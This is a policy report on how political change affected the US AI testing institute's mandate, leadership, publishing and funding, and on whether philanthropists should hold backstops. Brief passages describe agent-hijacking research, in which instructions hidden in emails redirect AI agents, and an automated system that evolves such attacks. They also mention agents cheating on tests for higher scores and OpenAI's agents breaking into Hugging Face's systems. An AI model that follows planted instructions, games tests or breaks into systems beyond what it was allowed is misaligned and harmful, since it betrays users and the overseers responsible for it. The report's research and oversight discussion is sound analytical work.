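# Political volatility of government funding for AI safety research and the case for philanthropic backstops

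## Who pays for AI safety research, and what a backstop would be

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Private donors began funding it before most governments did. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $1 million to a non-profit working on AI risk about a decade ago. Governments followed in 2023, when the United States and the United Kingdom each set up a public body to test new AI models. Elections, budget fights and appointments can change what such a body does from one year to the next. Philanthropists therefore have to decide whether to maintain a backstop, meaning private money or organisations ready to continue the work if government support lapses.

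The UK's AI Security Institute groups its research under headings that represent the field fairly well. Alignment researchers study how reliably AI systems behave as their makers intend, and how to make them more reliable. Control researchers assume that a system may be somewhat misaligned and look for ways to oversee and contain it. Safeguards researchers measure how well a model's protective features, such as refusing to help build a weapon, hold up against people who want to misuse it. The institute also studies whether models can assist cyber attacks, copy themselves without permission or manipulate people.

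Much of this relies on model evaluation, or testing. Evaluators give a model tasks, often before its public release, and record what it can do and what it will do. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares this to the car crash tests of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs cars with dummies in them into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison doesn't extend to setting standards. AI companies share their models with US testers voluntarily and, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to what the testers find.

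### The payers and their amounts

Governments, philanthropic foundations and AI companies pay for AI safety research. The US government funds a small testing body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The body began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its British counterpart reports funding of £66 million (roughly $85 million) per financial year and more than 100 technical staff.

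Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest private donor and draws most of its money from Tuna and Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its recent totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a yearly process that recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn to make, and its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the expected total. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, is a newer donor. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants over the following year, which WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes in detail.

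| Payer | Latest amount | What the amount covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | The institute's yearly funding | FedScoop |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million per financial year | The institute's yearly funding | AI Security Institute |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million (2025); over $1 billion expected for 2026 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, some of them for several years | Coefficient Giving |
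| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.92 million (2025 round) | Grants to several causes, AI safety among them | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion (pledge for the year from March 2026) | Health, jobs, mental health and AI risks, with no stated share for AI safety | WTOP News |

The last row needs the most caution. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists AI model safety as one of four areas in a single programme, alongside biological threats, cyber security and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation also has little track record. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies two AI safety grants within that total, together worth just under $2 million.

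AI companies pay mainly for research by their own staff. That spending is hard to separate from the cost of building their products, so the table leaves it out. They also fund some outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in late 2023 to create the AI Safety Fund, which totals a little over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI put $7.5 million into a British research fund in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. To explain the grant, the company argued that developers are best placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, while independent teams can pursue ideas that suit no single company's plans. A sceptic would add that companies have an interest in what researchers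 find out about their products, which is another reason to want other funders.

Private donors already outspend the US institute by a wide margin. Coefficient Giving counts a multi-year grant in full in the year it makes the commitment, whereas the institute's $10 million is for one year. But even if all of the 2025 commitments were spread over three years, they would come to $117 million a year, nearly twelve times the institute's funding. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology. Each will receive more than twice the institute's annual funding from this one donor. Other federal agencies pay for some research on reliable AI, so $10 million understates total federal spending, but it is the right figure for the body whose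 job is to test the most advanced models.

Private funding may grow much more. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It had pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Those sums are for philanthropy of every kind, and nobody knows how much will reach AI safety.

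In the United States, private funding for AI safety research exceeds public funding, so a philanthropic backstop would not be a modest reserve behind a large public programme. If the US institute lost its whole budget, Coefficient Giving could match the $10 million with about 1% of what it expects to commit this year. It would be harder to replace what the institute has because it is part of a government, such as its standing with other agencies. In Britain, the money itself would matter, because a donor would need several times as much to replace the UK institute's budget. ABC News puts the US institute's budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer put the British budget at almost six times the US one.

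### How public money reaches a US programme

The president begins the yearly budget cycle by sending Congress a request, which has no legal force and which Congress often disregards. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked for a 57% cut to the National Science Foundation, a main federal funder of basic research, and a 24% cut to NASA. Appropriators from both parties mostly ignored these requests, as FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported, and their bill gave the foundation $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion the year before. A request for a large cut is therefore weak evidence that a programme is about to lose its money.

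Congress can also pass an authorization, a law that establishes a programme and may cap its spending but supplies no money. In June 2026, for example, the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the US institute into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's figure is $20 million a year. According to FedScoop, Obernolte thinks the institute will need closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment to that effect but withdrew it on the ground that nobody could yet know the right amount.

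Agencies get the money they spend from appropriations, laws that provide funds for a fiscal year, which in the United States begins on 1 October. Congress divides appropriations among twelve bills, one of which covers the Commerce Department, including NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft of that bill released in November, assigns sums to individual agencies, attaches conditions, and sometimes sets a date when the money expires. For example, the department's trade agency would get $590 million, of which $102 million would remain available until September 2028.

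Congress seldom finishes all twelve spending bills on time, so it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. The current one expires on 11 December 2026, and without a new law federal agencies would face their third funding lapse of the year, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), from the law firm Akin. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office has since asked for exceptions to a stopgap that would last until 31 March. A stopgap makes it harder for a small programme to grow, because last year's amount carries over and an increase generally needs a special exception, known as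 an anomaly, for which the programme competes with submarines and missile defence.

After Congress appropriates money, the administration still has to spend it. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress has to answer. Patty Murray and Rosa DeLauro, the Democrats in line to lead the appropriations committees from January, both believe the practice violates the Impoundment Control Act, which limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has provided. Akin expects them to demand restrictions on pocket rescissions.

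The US institute's legal basis is a separate issue from its funding. Through an executive order, a president directs agencies under existing constitutional and statutory powers, and a successor can revoke the order alone. Passing or repealing a statute requires the consent of both chambers of Congress and the president, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The executive branch set up the institute without a statute of its own. Codification, which means writing the institute into law, would prevent a new administration from abolishing it by order. Obernolte argues in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* that it would be unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency when the work needs a long-term mission. Even after codification, Congress could deny the institute funding, and unless the statute provides otherwise, a president's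 appointees could still choose who runs it and what it works on first.

### What counts as political volatility

Political volatility is change in a public programme caused by politics rather than by the programme's results. It takes five forms, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Money | A new parliamentary majority halves a testing institute's budget in its first spring. |
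| Mandate | A minister tells an institute that studied loss of control over AI to work only on promoting exports. |
| Leadership and staff | A president dismisses a director a week after her appointment, and six senior evaluators resign. |
| Publication | Evaluators go on testing models, but the ministry stops releasing their reports. |
| Independence | An institute has to clear its findings with a political adviser before anyone else may see them. |

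A government institute can become less stable even when its budget holds steady. The US institute's funding stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. Yet by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

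Public support can also shrink through justified cuts and slow decline, neither of which is volatility. A cut is justified when a government closes a programme because its tests proved unreliable or because another agency does the same work better. A donor who replaced that money would be paying for something that had failed on its merits. In a slow decline, the budget stays the same while prices rise and the work grows, without any election or quarrel to blame. The flat $10 million arguably fits this description better than it fits volatility, given how much more capable the models have become. A reserve that opens only when government support lapses would never open for a slow decline, so someone would have to pay every year instead.

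The reasons for a decision and its timing are the best evidence for telling these cases apart. A dismissal within days of an appointment, with no review of the work, suggests politics, while a cut that follows a published review suggests a non-political reason. Officials can, however, present a political decision as a managerial one. Evidence cannot settle the mixed case in which an elected government openly says it has other priorities. That change is political and so counts as volatility here, but the government may have been fully entitled to make it.

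### Four choices for a funder

If a government begins to fund a line of research that a foundation has been supporting, the foundation could withdraw and spend its money elsewhere. This full handoff frees the most money for other purposes, but it leaves no backstop if the government later stops funding the work.

A backstop could instead share the cost with government, as in Britain's Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute created the project, and OpenAI, Microsoft and others have added money to bring the total to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million each. The institute oversees the selection, and OpenAI has said that its contribution does not influence the process, as Business Today reported. This arrangement is still vulnerable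 to political volatility. If the government partner drops out, the private partners still have their money but lose the people who were choosing the projects, unless they have planned for that.

A cash reserve is money that the foundation sets aside and spends only when government support lapses. It keeps the foundation's options open, and a determined funder can release it quickly. Coefficient Giving, for example, recently approved an initial $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. But it also argues that organisations need time to expand and hire, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If that is right, a foundation could release its reserve promptly but before anyone is ready to do the work.

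Standing capacity avoids that delay but costs more, because the foundation pays working teams every year, whether or not government support has lapsed. Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI have this effect, although the funder made them to support the research and not as insurance. Redwood has already done work that one might expect from a public investigator. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate, as Stan recounts. Redwood could help because its team already existed and OpenAI gave it access.

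### The argument for a backstop

Set out in full, the case for a backstop has six premises:

1. Government support for AI safety research is volatile in ways that matter to the work.
2. Lapses in that support are costly.
3. Private money can replace what a lapse takes away.
4. Private money is steadier than government support, or at least fails at different times.
5. A reserve, in cash or in working teams, does more good than other uses of the same money.
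6. Holding it does not weaken public provision or override legitimate political decisions.

If all six premises are true, a donor has good reason to maintain a backstop. If any one is false, the argument fails as stated, though it may still hold for some functions. For example, a foundation might be able to keep a team of alignment researchers together but unable to get the access to unreleased models that a government tester has. The third premise would then hold for the research but not for the testing.

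The fourth premise claims less than it may appear to, and rightly, because a backstop need not be more dependable than the funding it protects. If government support has a one-in-five chance of lapsing over some period, private support has a one-in-four chance, and the two are independent, both will lapse in the same period only one time in twenty. If instead a common cause makes private support fail whenever government support does, the chance of losing both is one in five and the backstop adds nothing. The backstop's value therefore depends on how far the two risks move together, which is an open question when so much of the expected private money depends on the share prices of AI companies.

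A donor could accept the first five premises but reject the sixth, and conclude that the backstop was a mistake. Legislators may feel less need to fund a public institute if they know that a foundation will step in. Private employers also recruit from the same small pool of experts as government. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, whom the UK institute's website lists as its chief scientist. Such a grant adds to the private capacity that would survive a lapse in British support, but if it also draws senior people out of government, it weakens the public side in the meantime.

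## How the US institute's mandate, leadership and publishing changed

The US institute received $10 million in each of three fiscal years, but between October 2023 and December 2026 it had three names and three directors, and in mid-2026 it stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. These changes bear on the first premise of the case for a backstop, that government support is volatile in ways that matter to the work. Some of them harmed the work much more than others.

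### What the Biden order required and what survived it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. Its most demanding provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies that trained very large models had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their safety test results, and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. This initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. Two days later the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which the order had not mentioned, and the institute took on much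 of the testing work.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. That ended the reporting duty before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule, proposed in September 2024, that would have required regular reports. On 23 January Trump signed another order directing officials to review actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

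The institute survived because the revoked order had not created it and because its access to models rested on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed them in August 2024, and both still had working relationships with the institute in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report. Testing continued through the change of president, but the institute lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025, and the government lost a legal claim to information from the companies. The legal claim matters because a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when its test results are embarrassing.

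### The new task list of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had served as a guise for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. A week later, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI remained part of NIST. NIST itself had an acting director, and six of the seven other officials on its list of leadership changes were also acting.

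The table sets Lutnick's list against the work that the Biden administration gave the institute.

| Area | Under Biden | From June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Tests before and after release, under voluntary agreements | Unclassified tests, under voluntary agreements | Kept |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
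| Guidelines | Safety, security and testing of models | Security of AI systems, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Narrowed |
| Advice to regulators | Technical guidance on authenticating content, discrimination and transparency | Absent | Dropped |
| Foreign AI | No separate task | Tests of adversaries' systems for weaknesses, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Work abroad | A network of government institutes to share safety science | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US dominance of standards | Replaced |

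The White House added to this list with its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which recommended over 90 federal actions. More than 25 of them name NIST, according to a NIST presentation (2026). Several continued existing work, such as the instruction to build and maintain tests for national security risks. Others reflected the administration's politics. NIST was to study whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points, and to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. The instruction to revise the framework applied to NIST as a whole and had little to do with testing advanced models. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

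Lutnick's list of risks in the new mandate mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' AI. This gap became more serious in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. None of the institute's five focus areas in March 2026 used the word "safety"; they concerned the adoption of American AI, its security and competition with China. But Lutnick introduced the risks with "such as", which left staff some room to study others. They published research on how AI agents try to cheat on standardised tests to get higher scores, which bears on whether systems do what their makers intend.

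The institute began its research on agent hijacking under the old mandate and built on the same method under the new one. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read during a task, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. The institute's staff built a copy of Google's office software, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and tried hijacking agents inside it. They published their first results in January 2025, the month of the handover. Under the CAISI name, they added an automated system that generates attacks and improves them by evolutionary search, keeping the more successful attacks and varying them. The system measures how much effort an attacker needs to break a given model. According to NIST, this work showed that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers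 who adapt. NIST also said it showed that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones, a comparison that suited the new mandate.

The institute also kept its privileged access to leading companies' models. Its agreements with the companies let testers use models before and after release, and waived terms of service that forbid attempts to break the models. It chaired a taskforce on national security risks whose members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and the Pentagon. The record up to the spring of 2026 therefore fits a programme that had changed its priorities and vocabulary but kept most of its technical work.

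### A director removed and an announcement deleted

In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer.

Explanations for this differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post account that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. Hindustan Times adds that some officials saw the removal as part of the administration's feud with that company. It is reasonable to keep a company's recent employee out of the job of testing its products, but the department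 could have applied that rule before it appointed him. None of these accounts mentions a fault in his work, and four days was probably too short a time to find one. By the test of reasons and timing, this is the clearest case of political volatility in the institute's record.

His replacement was Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Whatever the motive for the change, the institute still had a director with long experience in federal science.

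On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give government scientists new models to check for security flaws before public release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 11 May, and that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. A month later, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order. Neither report indicates that the agreements ended, so the deletion is better evidence of White House control over the institute's public statements than of any loss of testing.

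### The June order and the halt to published assessments

Trump was due to sign a draft of the executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, raised concerns. He privately signed a reduced version on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. In the signed version, Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to his refusal to stifle it with burdensome regulation.

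The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to require licences or advance approval.

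This changed the institute's position more than the June 2025 renaming had. In March the NSA was one member of a taskforce that the institute chaired, but under the June order the NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the threshold. A national security memo from the same week named security officials, but not the institute, in its section on AI threats. Hindustan Times reported that some administration officials complained that the order had told a new group to do what the institute was already doing. But Transformer relayed reports that the institute would still have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards.

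In the week after the signing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman did not address the halt directly, but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting the public while promoting innovation.

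The administration could defend some secrecy on security grounds. Merve Hickok criticises the order but concedes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. She objects to the lack of any substitute for publication. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Academic researchers and smaller companies will therefore not know where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently.

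The security argument also covers only part of what the institute used to publish. It is a strong reason to withhold detailed results on a model's ability to attack computer networks, but a much weaker reason to withhold a report on whether DeepSeek, a Chinese model, repeats Communist Party narratives. The institute had published such a report, and the AI Action Plan had encouraged that work. A government worried about leaks could have withheld the detailed cyberattack results and kept releasing reports like the one on DeepSeek.

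The halt outlasted the order's 60 days, which ended on 1 August. That month, members of Congress began asking why the institute's reports had stopped. They had not resumed by 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). None of the news reports attributes the halt to poor work, and OpenAI was publicly asking the government to give the institute more resources at the time. On this evidence, officials stopped publication because of security concerns and a struggle over who should control testing, and the halt hurt everyone outside government who had used the results.

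The institute's tests seem to have had little influence inside government even before Fall left. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two powerful Anthropic models. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technology, and his staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their evaluations had little apparent effect on the outcome. An institute can thus keep its testers and its access to models while becoming much less useful to the public and to policymakers.

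### A vacant post and a third name

Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said that everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). If so, his departure was planned and is little evidence of political pressure. But it would also mean that after Burns, the department had put nobody in charge who was expected to stay. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had still not done so almost 16 weeks later, when the Associated Press published its story. That delay is harder to explain than the resignation, since Raman was already assessing candidates before Fall left.

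In late September Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. He said that current systems have moved beyond imitating or automating human intelligence, and that the new term better reflects their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. But the order temporarily gave the new term the same definition that federal law already gives to artificial intelligence, and asked officials to propose another within 60 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

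NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) shows that such a change can be shallow. NIST modified the page on 30 September 2026, and it now has the new title. But its summary describes research, testing, guidelines and standards, and its banner image caption still refers to "different areas of AI".

By 12 October the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The first renaming came with a new list of tasks, while the second followed a government-wide change of terms. Neither is good evidence that the institute lost the ability to test models. The hijacking research continued through the first renaming, and Transformer's two sources said in mid-2026 that model testing and research were proceeding as they had under Biden. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was still the institute's head of AI safety a year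 after the department removed "safety" from the institute's name.

A donor who released a reserve when the name changed in June 2025 would therefore have paid to replace work that was still going on. The publication halt would have been a better signal, because it deprived people of publications they relied on. The halt also makes further losses harder to detect. The evidence that testing continued comes mostly from the institute's own publications and presentations up to March 2026, and from a few anonymous sources in the summer. The Associated Press reported in November that staff had left the institute, but did not say when they left. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much testing the institute's team still does.

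### Closer to the White House

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force tasked with coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and operators of critical infrastructure. The other members he named came from the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). None came from the Commerce Department, which houses the institute. The force has 120 days to produce recommendations.

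Eight days later, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior institute officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which carries the Reuters story, a White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. A senior Commerce official added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute. That would put the invitation in about April, the month Burns was removed.

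Two former officials described informal reporting to a White House office to the Associated Press in November, a looser arrangement than the move The Information described. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. The two accounts are compatible, but it is unclear whether the move has taken place.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also objects to the administration's wider treatment of model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the institute prominence and perhaps more money.

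The Mythos episode gives some support to the hope of more influence, because advisers near the president settled the matter and the institute's tests counted for little. Those advisers might have listened more to testers who worked beside them. But the arrangement is more worrying now that the institute has stopped publishing its assessments. Outsiders cannot compare the findings with what the White House does about them, so they cannot tell whether officials are listening to the testers or pressuring them. The institute's allocation was still $10 million at the time of the Associated Press report.

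Influence that depends on one patron can also disappear quickly. Cairncross left on 19 November, within six months of ordering a stop to the institute's publications and less than six weeks after reports that some of its leaders would work under him. A person close to the White House said that Trump had supported firing him, days after technology failures disrupted air travel and banking. But Axios had described the departure as amicable, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replaced him temporarily, and the Senate will need to confirm a permanent successor.

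### Volatility without a change of president

Every change in 2026 happened under the same president, and all but Cairncross's departure became public before the November midterm elections had any effect. The handover of January 2025 arguably disrupted the institute's daily work less than the period from April to November 2026, when the director changed twice, publication stopped and the institute was given a new reporting line. Someone watching only for a transfer of power between parties would therefore have expected the disruption in 2025 rather than 2026.

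Rivalry within the administration explains part of this. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluation to give more weight to security, while Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow the industry. Their relative strength changed from month to month. Sacks had left his post by the spring but still helped stop an order in May. The June order was a win for Cairncross and Bessent, but by 18 June the two were in conflict with each other, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The institute had no statute to fix its role and no permanent director for much of this time, so it was poorly placed to defend its work against either side.

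The technology explains another part of the change, and this part is weaker evidence of political volatility. Mythos, a commercial product, could carry out cyber attacks. That gave the government good reason to bring in its security agencies, and an administration of any party might have done so. Politics better explains how officials made the change. They withdrew an announcement within a week, dropped a draft order on the day of signing, and gave new agencies a task without settling what the old one should do.

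The November elections could bring further change, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who promise to investigate AI companies and the administration's dealings with the industry. Congress could press for the missing assessments, but it could also move the work elsewhere. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would make the NSA, an intelligence agency, the lead reviewer of powerful models and require developers to give it access before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine the models, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, which would give government testing legal force for the first time.

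Security agencies do publish some of what they learn. On 2 December, CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director's office issued a joint statement on what the newest American models can do in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital communications secret. They confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and judged that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not identify the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The statement is a poor substitute for a full technical assessment because it doesn't give other researchers enough detail to check its conclusion.

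The administration is relying more on testing that companies arrange for themselves. In September it persuaded leading developers to sign a voluntary accord on safety controls. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. In the same report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, asked what role is left for government testing if the largest companies are to build or hire their own evaluators, a question the administration had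 not publicly answered by early December.

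## What happened to the US institute's money and legal footing

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise the US institute's budget, which had been flat at $10 million a year, to $27 million. The institute is less secure than those figures suggest, because its money comes through NIST, whose laboratory budget the same request would cut by 14%, and no statute requires the institute to exist.

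### Ten million dollars or eleven

The table separates NIST's laboratory money, which pays for the institute, from earmarks, which members of Congress direct to named outside projects. The NIST figures come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) and an earlier edition of the same presentation. NIST's totals also include manufacturing programmes and building repairs. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash means these documents give no figure for the institute.

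| Fiscal year and stage | US institute | NIST laboratories | Earmarks | NIST total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | 10 | 857.2 | 303.0 | 1,460.0 |
| 2025, enacted | 10 | 857.2 | 0 | 1,157.0 |
| 2026, requested | – | 707.2 | 0 | 831.9 |
| 2026, enacted | 10 | 843.9 | 663.2 | 1,847.1 |
| 2027, requested | 27 | 729.2 | 0 | 854.0 |
| 2027, House committee | – | 725.4 | 274.6 | 1,299.8 |

The $10 million for 2026 is a ceiling. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the spending law's explanatory statement, which gives "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" to the institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget as Senate Rejects Gutting NASA* lists $10 million for the institute and $45 million for other AI work, so the institute's share is part of the $55 million. On a literal reading, NIST could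 have spent $6 million on the institute and $49 million on its other AI research and still complied with the statement. The agreement also stops agencies from cutting a listed programme without the appropriations committees' approval. This gives the institute some protection, though the words "up to" make it debatable what counts as a cut.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the institute's existing base at $11 million and does not explain the extra million. NIST probably added it from money it was free to allocate in its general laboratory budget, since the submission puts all of NIST's AI work at $56 million in 2026, which is also $1 million above the minimum that Congress set.

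Figures for the 2027 request also differ. The budget submission adds $16 million to the base for a total of $27 million, while Gates and Szakal give $28 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, lists a $17 million increase for all of NIST's AI work, of which $16.053 million would expand the institute and $0.947 million is an adjustment to the existing base. Gates and Szakal appear to have counted the whole $17 million as the institute's, so $27 million is the better figure.

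The institute also received money from outside the yearly appropriation. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects, awarded it $10 million, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, shows that it has transferred all the money and lists repayment at 20%. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, welcomed the award but argued that AI safety needs consistent appropriations. She and Jay Obernolte had unsuccessfully requested another $10 million in the regular budget, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

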